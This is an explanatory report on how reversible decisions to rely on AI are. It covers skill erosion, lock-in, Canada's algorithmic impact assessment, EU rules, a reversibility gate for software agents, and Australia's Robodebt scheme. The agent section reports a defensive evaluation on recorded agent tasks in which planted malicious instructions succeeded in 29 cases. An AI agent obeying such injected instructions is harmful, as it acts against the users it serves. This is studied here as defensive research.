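# Assessing how reversible today's AI deployment and delegation decisions are

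## What it means to reverse a decision to rely on AI

An AI deployment is reversible to the degree that an organisation can undo its decision to rely on the system and get back what it had before. Companies and governments now give AI systems work ranging from drafting letters to assessing benefit claims, and some of these decisions are much harder to reverse than others. A firm can cancel a software subscription in an afternoon, but it needs much longer to replace the people who used to do the work. Economists and scholars of technology have studied such choices since the 1970s, mostly in cases involving forests, roads and typewriters, and much of their work also applies to AI.

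### Three ways of going back

A hypothetical insurance office with forty claims handlers gives their work to an AI system from an outside supplier. The system reads each claim, decides whether to pay and sends the letter. Two years later, thirty of the handlers have left and the other ten deal with complaints. The manager then learns that the system has been refusing valid claims for water damage.

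"Undoing" the decision could now mean three things. The office can reopen the refused claims, pay what it owes and compensate people for the delay. This is output reversal, which means correcting or compensating for something an AI system has already decided or done. The office can also make a supplier switch, replacing the supplier's model with another company's but leaving the work with AI. Or it can return the work to people or to a process that does not use AI, which is withdrawal from AI.

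Doing one of these does not accomplish the others. An office may switch suppliers smoothly and remain as dependent on AI as before. Withdrawal does not help a policyholder who sold her car to pay for a new ceiling. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), an analysis of how AI could contribute to catastrophe, likewise says that once people or other systems have acted on a harmful output, shutting down its source may prevent further damage while the earlier consequences remain.

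*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes something close to a withdrawal of AI at a Finnish IT services firm of almost 1,000 people. For over a decade, the firm had used a specialised program to account for its fixed assets (equipment and other long-lived property). The program was conventional software, but it calculated depreciation and filled in the tax forms with little human effort, which is what firms now ask of AI. In 2015 management replaced it with a general accounting system that lacked these functions, and the accountants had to do the work semi-manually.

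The accountants could not tell management which features the new system needed, because they did not know everything the old one had been doing. Months later the balance sheet stopped matching, and they traced the problem to depreciation differences that nobody had allocated for two years. One accountant had lost some of her skills, and another had never done the work without the program. They recovered by studying the regulations, copying the old program's tax form into a spreadsheet, writing manuals, taking courses and buying advice from the vendor of the program their firm had just dropped.

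The study shows how a firm can lose an ability without knowing it, but not how common this is, because only three of the people interviewed had worked with both systems. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), a later case study of automation in accounting, likewise concludes that workers and managers may both fail to acknowledge the erosion while it is happening. A firm that hasn't acknowledged the erosion will underestimate what it would take to stop using the system.

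### Reversal cost and residual loss

Reversal cost is the money, time and performance lost in undoing a decision, measured from the day someone decides to undo it. For the claims office, it includes recruiting and training handlers, slower service while they learn, and the wages of staff who review two years of refused claims. It excludes what the office paid to install the system. That money is a sunk cost, which the office cannot recover by abandoning the system, so it should affect whether the office buys the system but not whether it later stops using it.

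Residual loss is what stays lost after the reversal is complete, however much anyone spends. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax administration used a self-learning algorithm from 2013 to 2019 to flag benefit applications as possible fraud, with dual nationality as a risk factor (Frimpong, 2026, *AI Debris*). A parliamentary inquiry found that the authorities had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, and often made them repay tens of thousands of euros. In more than 1,600 instances, by Frimpong's account, youth-protection services removed children from their homes as a secondary result of the financial and administrative damage. The state can return the money with interest, but the years those children spent away from home are a residual loss.

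Frimpong sorts what a withdrawn AI system leaves behind into six kinds of "debris": damaged legitimacy, unresolved accountability, lost human capability, corrupted data, leftover procedures and lasting disadvantage for the people it harmed. The list is useful, but it mixes the two quantities. Staff can clean corrupted records and rewrite old procedures, so these belong mainly to reversal cost. Lost capability could belong to either quantity, depending on whether anyone remains who can teach it. The evidence is also uneven. There is no independently verified account of how Amazon's abandoned hiring tool, Frimpong's other case, affected recruiters' judgment afterwards, and Frimpong presents any lasting effect there as inference.

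### Why the cost usually grows

Reversibility is a matter of degree. Most decisions fall between a setting that a clerk can change back and a loss that nothing can repair, and it is often unclear where. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, showing that a loss is permanent requires evidence about why restoration will remain unavailable, not just a long failure to recover.

A decision can also become harder to reverse after an organisation has made it, because handlers forget the work or leave, and the office redesigns its forms around the AI system and commits the savings elsewhere.

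Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, uses a mathematical model to isolate the effect of forgetting skills. Each person works either with or without AI. Working without AI yields a benefit equal to the person's skill, a number between 0 and 1, while working with AI yields a fixed benefit, *b*, regardless of skill. Skill rises towards 1 with practice and decays towards 0 with reliance on AI, and people tend to copy colleagues who are doing better.

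For illustration, Lambiotte assumes that people reconsider their use of AI about once a week and that skills adapt over about five weeks. At those rates, the equations imply that an individual expert who uses AI for one week needs about three weeks of practice to get back to 90% of full skill, and one who uses it for five weeks needs about nine. Recovery never takes more than twelve weeks, however long the expert has used AI, because the amount of skill that can be lost is limited.

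A whole population can get stuck relying on AI. In the simplest version of the model, experts take up AI only if *b* is above 1, meaning that AI-assisted work beats expert work. Once everyone relies on AI, however, the population returns to independent work only if *b* falls below about 0.32, because anyone who tries working alone starts with almost no skill and may give up before regaining enough for others to want to copy them. When *b* is between about 0.32 and 1, the population can keep whichever habit it already has.

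A temporary advantage can therefore have permanent effects. Lambiotte ran simulations in which people occasionally chose a way of working at random. Lambiotte raised *b* from 0.6 to 1.2 for a while, as a period of low prices might, and then restored it. Every simulated population went back to working mostly without AI after a 15-week boost, but none did after a 17-week boost. The model was not calibrated on data, so the exact numbers of weeks mean little. More usefully, in the simplest version of the model, the threshold for returning depends on how fast people relearn a skill, not on how fast they lose it. Retraining should then do more for reversibility than slowing the loss of skill.

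The model also keeps everyone in the population, whereas real employers lose staff. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026), a paper on replacing staff with AI, argues that firms that deplete their workforce may keep up their output while losing the capacity to recover when something breaks. The claims office's ten remaining handlers might relearn the job in a few months, but the thirty who left now work for other employers.

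### Where the idea comes from

The economics of irreversible decisions began with land use. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) considered choices such as building on wild land when nobody yet knows how much people will come to value it. Henry's example was a ring road through public forests around Paris.

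Suppose, for illustration, that the road is worth 100 and the forest will turn out next year to be worth either 160 or 20, with equal odds. The forest is worth 90 on average, so a planner who goes by averages builds now and expects to gain 10. A planner who waits will build only if the forest proves to be worth 20, which gives a gain of 80 half the time, or 40 on average. Waiting is better as long as the delay costs less than 30.

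Henry proved more generally that replacing uncertain values with their averages leads to irreversible decisions more often than is optimal, even for someone who does not mind risk. But waiting has no extra value if the planner learns nothing during the year. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a later theoretical paper, finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods. The effect also applies beyond forests. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) observes that most business investment can be delayed but is largely unrecoverable once made.

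A planner can leave a forest untouched while learning about it, but an office learns much of what it needs to know about an AI system by using it, and that use makes the decision to rely on it harder to reverse. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, change is easy but nobody can foresee the need for it. By the time the need is apparent, change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming", in Collingridge's words as quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012). *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on the dilemma, attributes the later difficulty to groups that have formed around the technology and have an interest in its continuing. In the claims office, these might be the supplier and a finance director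 who has already spent the savings.

*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) notes that Collingridge himself criticised the dilemma and proposed ways to keep a technology controllable. For the claims office, that could mean trying the system on a tenth of its claims while the handlers keep doing the rest. The office would learn from the trial and still have the handlers as a fallback if the system fails.

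Lock-in is a state in which an inferior or unwanted arrangement persists, even after everyone has seen its faults, because leaving it costs too much. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, illustrated it with the typewriter keyboard. Typists learned the layout that most machines had, and employers bought machines to suit the typists they could hire. Each of these choices made the layout more attractive to the next typist or employer. Meanwhile, machines were becoming cheaper to convert while typists were becoming more expensive to retrain, so manufacturers built machines with the layout typists already knew.

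Whether QWERTY was inferior is disputed. David cited US Navy experiments in which a rival layout repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, finds that QWERTY and its foreign variants were highly efficient adaptations to users' needs, and Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) argues against the broader view that markets often get stuck on the wrong technology. David's observation about conversion costs does not depend on whether QWERTY was inferior. It also suggests that in an AI deployment, one model may become easier to exchange for another while the human skill becomes harder to replace.

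An organisation may keep relying on AI because it prefers to, rather than because it is locked in. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) models firms that assign each task to whoever does it most cheaply after accounting for risk. Once AI becomes cheaper than a given worker, the firm never switches back as long as the worker's costs and the institutional constraints stay fixed, even though switching costs almost nothing. The test for lock-in is whether the organisation would stop relying on AI if switching back were free.

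### Why the question arises for AI

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest argument that delegation to AI could become irreversible. It claims that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over that work, people lose some of the leverage this dependence gives them, even if no AI system seizes power. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose ground to firms that do not, and companies that profit from AI use their wealth to influence the rules. The result could be an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence.

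A decision to rely on AI can become harder to reverse even before AI is deployed, through what Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment". Firms and individuals stop investing in a skill once they expect AI to take it over. The human alternative then starts to decline, which becomes a further reason to deploy AI.

The argument is theoretical, and much of it depends on how capable AI becomes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. The pace of recent progress makes that assumption easier to accept than when Kulveit and colleagues wrote. It is harder to accept that many hard-to-reverse decisions would add up to a permanent loss. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that disempowerment is permanent only if people lose both their influence and every realistic means of restoring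 it, and that delegation alone does not show that either has happened.

They offer a more modest test that a single organisation can apply to itself, which is whether its delegation remains reversible in practice, not just whether it has a nominal right to withdraw. An organisation may have legal authority over a system and physical access to it, and still be unable to stop using it because it has no workable alternative. The claims office may be able to end its contract at thirty days' notice, but it has ten people for the work of forty. Independent fallbacks, retained expertise and tested changeover procedures narrow the gap between the right to withdraw and the ability to do so.

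The same gap can arise in one person's job. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) observes that a person's practical capacity to supervise or take over can change while they remain formally "in the loop." It proposes aiming for "governable dependence," meaning reliance that others can observe, that suits the role, and that preserves the human abilities the role still requires. The framework does not specify which abilities those are.

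### Five questions to ask of any case

Five questions make the practical test specific enough to compare a wrongly refused claim with a power station.

- **What must be restored?** The answer may be a correct decision, a running service or a human skill. In the Finnish firm it was the accountants' ability to do the calculations, which no one had listed as missing.
- **Who can order it?** A manager can end a contract, but may have no power over customers, competitors or former staff whose cooperation the reversal needs.
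- **How long does it take?** The clock starts when someone decides to reverse and stops when the thing is restored, which may be long after the system is off. Dutch government reports in 2021 showed that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received redress payments, according to Frimpong.
- **What does it cost?** Lost performance counts along with money. One Finnish accountant who had handled fixed assets on the side ended up spending most of her time on them.
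- **What stays lost?** This needs an answer of its own, because a large budget for reversal can hide a loss that no budget will repair.

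## Canada's algorithmic impact assessment: a rule that already scores reversibility

Canadian federal departments have had to rate the reversibility of their automated decisions since April 2020. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department must complete an impact assessment before it uses software to make, or help make, a decision about a client. The assessment is an online questionnaire, maintained by the Secretariat, about the project's likely effects. The resulting score determines which safeguards the department must adopt.

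The directive covers about 97 institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It applies even if an officer makes the final decision, so a program that only summarises a client's file for the officer still needs an assessment. A small pilot also needs one if its outputs affect real people. The directive excludes the Canada Revenue Agency, the armed forces, and systems that predate April 2020, unless a department has significantly changed those systems. More importantly for reversibility, it also excludes work that does not affect clients' rights or interests. A department can therefore hand its document drafting and programme evaluation to AI, and lay off the staff who did that work, without completing an assessment.

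Mabkhout (2026) points out in *Directive* that departments had published only 32 assessments by early 2026, while a federal register listed more than 400 AI systems. The comparison overstates the shortfall, because the register includes systems still under study and others the directive does not cover. But Mabkhout, a lawyer, also notes that a department that ignores the directive faces only internal consequences.

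### From answers to an impact level

The current questionnaire, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points. Questions about data account for 55 points, the decision's impact for 52, the project for 22, the system for 17, the algorithm for 15 and the type of decision for 8. The Secretariat sets the points for each question by judging its importance relative to the others, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, so the points reflect official judgment rather than measured harm.

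A project's score, as a percentage of the maximum, places it in one of four levels. The table combines the current score bands with the descriptions and requirements from the directive's 2023 text.

| Level | Score | Typical effects of the decision | Who makes the final decision | Outside experts consulted | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | The system may | None | No special approval |
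| II | 26–50% | Likely reversible and short-term | The system may | At least one | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | A person | At least one | The department's deputy head |
| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible and perpetual | A person | At least two | The Treasury Board |

From Level II upwards, the department must also explain its reasons to anyone it refuses a benefit or service. Training requirements become stricter as the level rises.

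Macdonald (2025) reports in *Responsible AI in the Canadian Federal public service* that the Secretariat published an updated directive in June 2025, after its fourth review. According to Mabkhout, the levels still range from reversible and brief effects to irreversible and permanent ones, and a person must still make the final decision at Levels III and IV. A draft of the update, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept Treasury Board approval at Level IV and added approval by an assistant deputy minister at Levels I and II.

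The human decision at Level III is a weaker protection than it appears. Mabkhout objects that the directive has no measures against automation bias, people's tendency to defer to a computer's recommendation. An officer who approves whatever the system proposes will satisfy the rule but catch few mistakes before they need reversing.

### How little reversibility counts

The scoring gives reversibility little weight, although the level descriptions make it look decisive. A system with the worst possible effects on clients would receive all 52 impact points. If it scored nothing elsewhere, it would reach 31%, which is Level II, the level for effects that are "likely reversible and short-term." With every available point for data as well, it would reach 63%, or Level III. Level IV requires 129 points, which is the maximum for impact, data and project combined.

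Reversibility and duration also share the 52 impact points with other factors, such as rights, equality, privacy, health, economic interests and the environment. The tool's scoring table gives totals only by area, but the 20 impact questions are worth 2.6 points each on average. Suppose one question covers reversibility and another covers duration, and each is worth one point for the mildest answer and four for the worst. Changing a project's effects from reversible and brief to irreversible and perpetual would then add six points, or 3.6% of the maximum. Doubling those weights would raise this to about 7%. Each level spans roughly 25%, so the two answers can change a project's level only when it is already close to a boundary.

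Reversibility was more prominent in an earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which had 51 risk questions and 126 points. Reversibility and expected duration were then the stated criteria for distinguishing the levels, whereas the current version lists them alongside the system's context and the risks of its data. The scoring changed less than the wording. The impact area held a third of the points then and holds 31% now, so the worst possible effects alone could not have raised a project above Level II under the old scoring either.

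A department that does not know the answer to a question must select the option with the fewest points. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but for questions about risk it lowers the score further. For example, a project might have 90 points, including those for the worst answers on reversibility and duration. If the department had not investigated either, the project would get 84 points under the illustrative weights, just under 50%, and would fall from Level III to Level II. The rule replaces an unknown risk with its best case, which is more optimistic than the average that Henry's planners mistakenly used.

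### Whether good safeguards lower the level

The questionnaire has another 41 questions, worth 77 points, about what the department is doing to reduce the risks. A department that earns at least 80% of those points (62 or more) has its risk score reduced by 15%. A project with 90 risk points starts at 53%, in Level III. The deduction lowers it to 76.5 points, or 45%, which is in Level II.

It is unclear whether the project's official level falls too. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat bases the level on the project's "score percentage" without specifying whether this is the original score or the reduced one. Its guidance says that implementing the required safeguards "does not alter the impact level," which only a new assessment can change. This could mean that the project stays at Level III whatever its safeguards, or that safeguards already declared in the questionnaire count towards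 the level while later ones count only at the next assessment. The second reading would at least explain why the tool calculates a reduced score.

If the reduced score sets the level, a project with 87 to 99 risk points can drop from Level III to Level II, where software may make the final decision. A project with 129 to 149 points can drop from Level IV to Level III and avoid going to the Treasury Board. The department could earn either reduction through consultation, good data and privacy protection, none of which makes an irreversible effect easier to reverse.

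### Reversing a decision and stopping the system

The directive requires much of what departments need for output reversal. They must record the system's decisions, monitor its results and tell clients how to challenge a decision. They must also keep the right to examine a supplier's software for an audit or a court case. An insurance office that had kept such records could find the water-damage claims its system wrongly refused and work out why.

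None of the risk or mitigation areas that the Secretariat lists covers whether a department could withdraw an AI system and still run its programme. If the insurance office were a Canadian department, it would score the same in those areas whether it kept all forty claims handlers or only ten.

The gap is visible in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning model in Employment Insurance, the federal programme for people who have lost their jobs. The programme had a backlog of cases in which an officer might need to recalculate a benefit. The model picks out the cases that matter most to claimants or to the programme, so that officers can deal with them first. If it ranks a case too low, an officer can still recalculate the benefit later, but the claimant will have waited longer for the money. Giving up the model would be harder, because the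 department would have to add officers or accept a longer backlog. How much harder depends on how many officers can still sort the cases themselves.

IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) cover a system that Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada uses to sort work permit applications from people already in the country. The system can also find an applicant eligible, but it never finds anyone ineligible. This limits one kind of harm, since a wrong finding favours the applicant. Reversing that finding can still be painful if the applicant has taken a job because of it. If the department withdrew the system, officers would have to resume the eligibility checks it had been completing.

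Both assessments used earlier versions of the questionnaire, but the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) did not set out to close this gap. Its sample questions covered topics such as who developed the system, which clients it would affect most and what happens to people it wrongly overlooks. None covered how the department would manage without the system.

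Departments must complete the assessment at the start of the design phase and again before launch, then update it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. This is a sensible response to Collingridge's dilemma, because it lets the department correct its early guesses about the effects on clients. But an update might not record the retirement of the last officer who knew how to do the work by hand, because that changes neither the software nor its scope.

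### The disputed fallback

One duty in the directive has come closer to covering withdrawal. The 2021 text required contingency systems or processes (Government of Canada, 2021). By 2023, the directive required recovery strategies and business continuity plans at the higher impact levels, in case the system was unavailable. The November 2024 draft deleted this requirement. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat explained that it duplicated the government's general security policy, which would continue to apply.

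The evidence is mixed on whether the continuity duty survived in the text now in force. Mabkhout's list of the requirements that depend on impact level does not include continuity, which suggests that the duty was removed. But Mabkhout places employee training at clause 6.3.9 and legal advice at 6.3.12, which leaves room for two clauses between them. The 2023 text had two clauses there, on continuity and security, while the draft had only the one on security. The Secretariat may therefore have kept a general continuity duty while removing it from the requirements for each level.

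Even the 2023 duty would not have been enough to prepare for withdrawing a system. A continuity plan, like the recovery times that banks set for their services, is based on the assumption that the system will be restored or replaced. Officers who can work overtime through a week-long outage may not be able to take the work back permanently.

### Reversibility in UN and European rules

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, include an older and stricter test. A company judges the severity of a harm by its scale, scope and "irremediable character," meaning the limits on restoring people to a situation at least equivalent to the one they were in before. This last criterion is close to residual loss. Under the UN's guidance, a harm can be severe on any one of these grounds, whereas in Canada's questionnaire low scores for data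 and system design can offset an irreversible effect.

The principles also say that a company that cannot deal with every harm at once should start with the most severe and with those that delay would make impossible to remedy. An insurer that finds a wrongly refused claim within a week can pay it before the policyholder sells her car. Whether the effect of a refusal is reversible may therefore depend on how quickly someone notices the mistake, which a single rating made before launch will not capture.

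The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, applies similar criteria to AI in its HUDERIA method, which its committee on AI adopted in November 2024. Assessors consider the scale, scope, reversibility and probability of possible harm to human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The method is voluntary guidance for governments and companies.

Article 7 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission add new uses to the list of high-risk systems, which the Act regulates most closely. The Commission must consider, among other criteria, how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome with the technical means available. It may not treat harm to health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible. At least for those harms, this avoids the Canadian problem of an unknown answer counting as a mild one. But the Commission applies the criterion to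 whole categories of use, and organisations do not have to apply it to their own deployments.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can decide not to use the system in a particular case, override or reverse its output, and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and the Council agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and benefit decisions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

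A stop button makes it technically possible to withdraw a system, but Article 14 does not require the organisation using the system to keep anyone who can take over the work.

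## Undoing outputs: software agents and Australia's Robodebt scheme

Stopping a system does not undo what it has already done. Correcting those earlier actions, called output reversal, varies widely in difficulty. A software agent, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks by operating other programs, may change a file that its user can restore in seconds. By contrast, Australia's Robodebt scheme sent hundreds of thousands of people demands for money that the government had no legal basis to claim. The government expects to still be compensating some of them in 2028, more than eight years after it abandoned the method behind the demands.

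### Five classes of agent action

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts the actions of software agents into five classes by what it would take to undo each one if it succeeded as requested. The classes do not measure severity, since an action that someone can compensate for may still do serious harm first.

| Class | What the class requires | Suggested policy for the agent |
|---|---|---|
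| R0: no effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Act alone |
| R1: restorable | A record of the earlier state exists, the agent or its user can write it back, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify |
| R2: compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3: hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort, or the action affects access, passwords, availability or physical objects | Ask every time |
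| R4: irreversible | The action discloses information, destroys something for good, or has another effect that nobody can recall or compensate for | Never act without a person's authorisation |

Suppose an agent at the insurance office described earlier edits a private claim file after the office's software has saved a copy. The edit is R1 if the agent has permission to overwrite the file and nobody outside the office has seen the change. The agent then pays a claimant twice. The duplicate payment is R2 if the office can reverse the transfer for a known fee, but R3 if the claimant has to agree to send the money back.

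The agent also emails a medical report to the wrong person. This is R4, because deleting the message from the office's outbox won't make the recipient forget it. Finally, the agent announces on the company's public page that its policies do not cover storm damage, and deletes the post an hour later when someone notices the mistake. This is also R4, because some readers may already have decided not to claim.

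Restoration returns things to their earlier state, while compensation produces a different state that the people affected accept as good enough. The difference can be trivial. Waghmare and Sufi class creating a database table as R2 because deleting the table can leave an empty internal record behind. The difference can also be large, as when a family is refunded the right amount after three months without the money. Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, observes that digital acts such as publishing a court sentence can have legal, financial or reputational consequences that spread through institutions and cannot be undone. Restoring the court's computer records from a backup, for example, would not repair the defendant's reputation.

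### How the gate works, and how well

The software assigns the classes using fixed rules, not an AI model. It covers 536 tools that agents can operate through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI systems to other programs. A registry gives each tool a class based on its broadest effect, and further rules lower the class for specific harmless uses, such as previewing an edit without making it. Any tool missing from the registry gets R4 unless a trusted source has described its effects. Canada's impact assessment does the opposite, giving an unknown answer the fewest points.

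A gate then pauses every R2, R3 or R4 action until a person approves it. For R0 and R1 actions, it leaves the user's existing permissions in force. The gate also tracks the agent's earlier actions. Once the agent has read any data, the gate reclassifies any later action that could send data outside as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list.

Most of the registered tools (62%) are R0. Of the 203 that change something, 115 are rated R4 and only 31 are rated R1. Even those 31 ratings are doubtful. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed, and agreed with the registry's rating on 75 of the 148 he rated. He kept only one of the 31 R1 tools in R1 and moved the other 30 to R2 or higher. Much of the disagreement was about whether an outsider might have seen the change and who could reverse it. With a single reviewer, who was also an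 author, the exercise cannot establish which ratings are right, but it does show how easily people can call an action restorable without agreeing on the conditions.

Waghmare and Sufi also applied the gate to recordings of 2,158 tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. In some of the recordings, testers had planted malicious instructions for the agent to find. In 29 tasks, such an attack succeeded and the researchers could identify the action responsible. The gate would have paused that action in all 29, while a simpler rule that pauses every action that changes something would have caught 18. The gate would have caught the other 11 because it treats visits to web pages as a possible way to leak data.

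That protection would have required a person's approval at least once in about 85% of the 770 ordinary tasks that the agent completed successfully. Only 119 would have finished without a pause. The simpler rule was almost as demanding. Because these were recordings, they cannot show whether users would have checked each request or clicked "approve" out of habit.

### When a backup erases later work

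Restoring even a perfect backup can erase work people have done since the mistake. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, then added a colleague's edit to a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed both edits in all four versions of the test. A more careful method compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file. It removed only the agent's edit when the edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the file unchanged for a person to sort out when they were on the same line.

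Databases had the same problem. In one test, an agent created a table and somebody else added a row to it. Deleting the table also deleted that row, but it made the database look as it had at the start, so a check that ignored the new row would count the restoration as successful. In another test, using the version-control program Git, the command meant to undo the agent's latest saved change left that change in place and instead removed a colleague's later one from the project's current history.

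The researchers designed these small tests to probe particular weaknesses, so the results do not measure how often recovery fails in ordinary use. They do show that a reversal should remove the mistake while keeping the legitimate work that people have done since. Keeping that work becomes harder the longer the mistake goes unnoticed.

The risk of irreversible loss also grows with the number of actions. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, point out that if each action has a probability *p* of contributing to an irreversible loss, the probability of at least one such loss in *N* independent actions is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With a risk of one in 10,000 per action, 20,000 actions give an 86% chance of an irreversible loss. The formula assumes that mistakes are unrelated, but in Robodebt the same faulty calculation produced debts for hundreds of thousands of people.

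### How Robodebt created its debts

Robodebt was conventional automation and involved no machine learning. Australia's Department of Human Services, later renamed Services Australia, ran it from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. The department had long compared the income people reported with their tax records, and officers had investigated about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, asking employers for details where necessary. From September 2016 the automated system sent 20,000 notices a week, according to the overview of a later public inquiry, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

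The fault was in a step called income averaging. Australian law bases a person's benefit on what they earn each fortnight, but the tax records gave one total for a longer period, often a year. The system divided that total evenly among the fortnights. If the person did not explain the difference between the averaged income and what they had reported, the system treated the averaged figure as their real income and calculated a debt.

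Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She reports everything correctly. The tax office has only her annual income, A$26,000, which the system averages over 26 fortnights. She therefore appears to have earned A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was on benefits and earning nothing. Under a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200, the system would calculate that she had been overpaid by A$400 a fortnight and bill her for A$5,200 that she does not owe.

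Averaging gives the right answer for someone whose pay never changes. But according to ANU Reporter, the academic Whiteford analysed government data and found that almost nobody on benefits who had an income had completely stable earnings during those years. The system relied on recipients to correct its errors, and many never got the chance. Notices went to old addresses, and in the 2015 trials only about 40% of people made contact. Others confirmed their annual income without being warned that the system would then average it.

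The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). Government lawyers had warned in late 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. The Royal Commission, which called the scheme "neither fair nor legal," found that its unfairness, cruelty and probable illegality were apparent by early 2017, and that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it then. The commissioner also found that oversight bodies had been ineffective, including the Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about the government, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA.

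### Stopped in a day, repaired over years

The government announced on 19 November 2019 that it would no longer use averaged income alone to raise debts. It did not need a replacement for the calculation. It kept some automation. An online system for checking people's past income was still running in 2021, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's report *Services Australia's Income Compliance Program* (Manthorpe, 2021).

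Repairing the debts was much slower, because Services Australia did not know which ones to cancel. Its records did not mark which debts relied on averaging, so staff had to open the cases and look for signs such as identical earnings every fortnight. The agency had assigned 750 people to this work by December 2019, according to InDaily's *Tax office rips $200m from returns over claimed Centrelink debts* (2019). By the end of February 2020 they had assessed 96% of the debts. When the agency widened the search to earlier debts and others it had missed, it found more than 97,000 additional debts that relied on averaging. In August 2020 it put the total at 525,648.

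The agency kept collecting debts while staff searched, and froze each one only after someone had classified it as averaged. Manthorpe argued that it should have frozen all of the scheme's debts at once, since briefly pausing a valid debt does far less harm than collecting an invalid one. The agency replied that its software could not separate these debts from others that the same person owed. Meanwhile, people with a debt could not get lump-sum advances on their benefits, in some cases even after the agency had confirmed that the debt relied on averaging.

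The government did not promise refunds until 29 May 2020, six months after it stopped averaging. It then expected to return more than A$720 million, including interest and recovery fees, to 373,000 people (The New Daily, 2020). It also reduced unpaid debts to zero. Most refunds went out between July and November 2020, although Services Australia still owes money to a very small number of former recipients because it lacks their current details, according to its page on *Robodebt refunds*.

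Robodebt would have failed all the conditions for R1. The agency had no adequate record of how it had calculated each debt. It also could not undo everything itself, because the 5,833 people it identified in September 2020 as still paying off averaged debts were using arrangements, such as direct debits, that only they could cancel. People had also acted on the demands for years, by paying them or going into debt.

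The refunds also resembled restoring a whole file from a backup, because the government cancelled the entire debt if any part of it relied on averaging, even if payslips supported the rest. This was quicker and fairer than making people wait for hundreds of thousands of recalculations, but it may have cancelled some valid debts. Manthorpe noted that the agency could still raise a new debt for the same period from better evidence, and asked it to tell people whether it intended to.

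Refunds did not cover what people had lost while the government held their money. A class action, which began on the day the government stopped averaging, first settled for A$112 million in 2021. That settlement gave nothing to people who had received a demand but paid none of it. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. These supported a new claim of misfeasance in public office, which requires, among other things, proof that officials knew their conduct was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was.

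The government agreed to a second settlement in September 2025, and the Federal Court approved it in June 2026. It is worth up to A$548.5 million: A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration, according to the judgment, Beach (2026), *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. The last two rows of the timetable below use dates from Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* (updated October 2026).

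| Date | Step | Time since averaging stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2019 | Government stops raising debts from averaged income alone | None |
| End of February 2020 | Staff have assessed 96% of the debts | 3 months |
| July–November 2020 | Most refunds go out | 8–12 months |
| 2022 | People receive money from the first settlement | 2–3 years |
| October 2026–March 2027 | Fixed payments of A$1,000 or A$1,750 from the second settlement | About 7 years |
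| From mid-2028 | Payments for individually assessed losses | More than 8 years |

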